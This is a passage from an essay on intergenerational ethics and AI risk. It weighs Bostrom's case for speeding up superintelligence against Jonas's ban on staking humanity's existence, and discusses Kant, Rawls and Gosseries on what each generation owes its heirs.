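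In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out much of what people care about, including the generations after them. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom does say that his analysis covers only some of the relevant considerations and doesn't by itself support any policy.

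Bostrom is right that delay has victims, and a cancer patient who would have lived with faster research loses as much as anyone killed by AI. But his approach doesn't fit well with the argument from past gambles. Optimists excuse what happened to the handloom weavers by pointing to their prosperous descendants, so they must give great weight to the interests of later people. They can't leave later people out when deciding how much risk to take with AI. The way Britain industrialized would be much harder to defend if only the people alive at the time had counted.

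### Jonas's rule

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas rejected calculations of this kind. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he accepted that all action involves some gambling, often with things that belong to other people. A bus driver risks the passengers' lives on every trip. But he thought nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole", a phrase quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

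Jonas argues that people can live without the best possible future but not without any future. A generation may give up its own comfort or safety for a great improvement, but it may not risk humanity, which doesn't belong to it. He also doesn't think later people's contentment would settle the matter. If they had lost their human dignity and didn't mind, he would count their lack of complaint as the worst accusation of all, because earlier people may have shaped their wishes.

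Jonas based the rule on a theory about nature. Young explains in *Hans Jonas* that Jonas believed nature strives towards conscious life and that this striving is good in itself. Bertrand (2019) finds in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that Jonas never really established the theory by reason alone. But people can accept the rule without the theory, just as a trustee can refuse to bet a child's inheritance without a theory of why children matter.

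Jonas allowed people to risk everything only to avert the worst, not merely to make life better. In his view, a government may enter a war that could destroy its country if surrender would certainly do so, but not to win a richer province. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought they were in a similar position, because they feared Germany would build one first.

Optimists could claim this exception for AI if humanity would probably destroy itself without it. They would need to show that this danger is at least as serious as the danger from AI, and that no safer remedy would work. The promise of cures for cancer and ageing would not be enough, because ageing kills every person but not humanity, which continues through new generations. Jonas was concerned with the worst that can happen to everyone, not the individual death that Bostrom's surgery patient is trying to avoid.

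Critics say the rule would forbid too much. Nearly anything people do has some tiny chance of leading to extinction. A new virus laboratory might leak, and a trade dispute might end in nuclear war. If "never" means not even one chance in a trillion, the rule would forbid both running the laboratory and closing it, since its research might have stopped a deadlier virus. Jonas also wanted people to give more weight to predictions of disaster than to hopeful ones, but someone can nearly always find a prediction of disaster on each side of a decision.

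The objection defeats the rule as an absolute ban on tiny risks, but it is much weaker against the rule as a way of dealing with risks that experts can explain and take seriously. A 5% chance of extinction in return for getting cures 50 years sooner can be rejected without an absolute ban, because the expected loss outweighs the gain once later generations are included in the arithmetic. Jonas's position differs from the arithmetic on smaller risks, such as one in a million, for a benefit that might last for thousands of years. There the arithmetic seems more sensible, provided someone can show the risk is that small.

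### What heirs owe

People who have gained from earlier generations' risks may feel that they owe something in return. In a 1784 essay on universal history, the philosopher Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to work only for the sake of later ones, as if putting up a building that only their distant successors will have the luck to live in. He thought this was necessary, however, because each person dies before developing all of humanity's abilities, but the species can go on developing them.

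Kant's answer works only if the species survives. The weavers' hardship at least contributed to something other people could use. If a later generation risks extinction and loses the gamble, everyone alive dies and no one is left to inherit what earlier generations built.

The American philosopher John Rawls took up the same puzzle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He didn't think it was unjust that later people benefit from earlier people's work without repaying them, since nobody can send anything back in time. He asked how much each generation should save. Rawls imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they belong to, and in his later version they choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He thought they would ask little of poor generations and more of richer ones. In his view, once a society has secure and just institutions, its main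 duty is to preserve them, and it no longer has to make each generation richer than the last.

Rawls was writing about saving, but the same question applies to risk. If every generation took a 5% chance of extinction to speed up progress, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 14 generations, or about 400 years. Someone who might belong to any of those generations has a strong reason to reject that rule, although the gains could tempt them if they expected to live early on. Rawls's method also leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, because everyone making the choice will live at some time.

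*Three Models of Intergenerational Reciprocity* (2009), by the Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries, examines the simpler idea that each generation, unable to repay the one before it, owes the next at least as much as it received. This matches how many people feel about a family home or a forest. The philosopher Brian Barry raised a difficulty by asking whether accepting an unexpected toffee apple obliges anyone to hand out toffee apples to others, and it seems not to. The idea also can't explain why the first generation owed anything, since it had received nothing.

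Even where reciprocity creates a duty, it concerns what people received, not how their ancestors got it. A woman whose grandfather won the family house at cards may owe her children a house, but she has no duty to gamble as he did. Similarly, people who inherited vaccines and railways may have a duty to pass on something as good, but that is no reason to copy the risks that produced them. Their inheritance also includes the chance to keep improving things and correcting mistakes, which extinction would permanently end.

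An optimist can fairly answer that someone who benefits from other people's risks but refuses to take any is a free rider, like a man who relies on tested medicines but thinks only strangers should volunteer for trials. This is a good reason for people today to accept some risks and costs themselves, for example by volunteering for medical trials or paying for safety research, but a poor reason to put all later people at risk as well, because they would bear most of the loss without having had the chance to refuse.

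Passing on an inheritance intact can require fixing parts of it. People today have also inherited nuclear waste, a warming climate and stocks of smallpox virus, and neglect can make such problems worse. New technology, perhaps including AI, could help address them. That may justify trying methods that could fail badly, as long as failure would leave people able to try something else.
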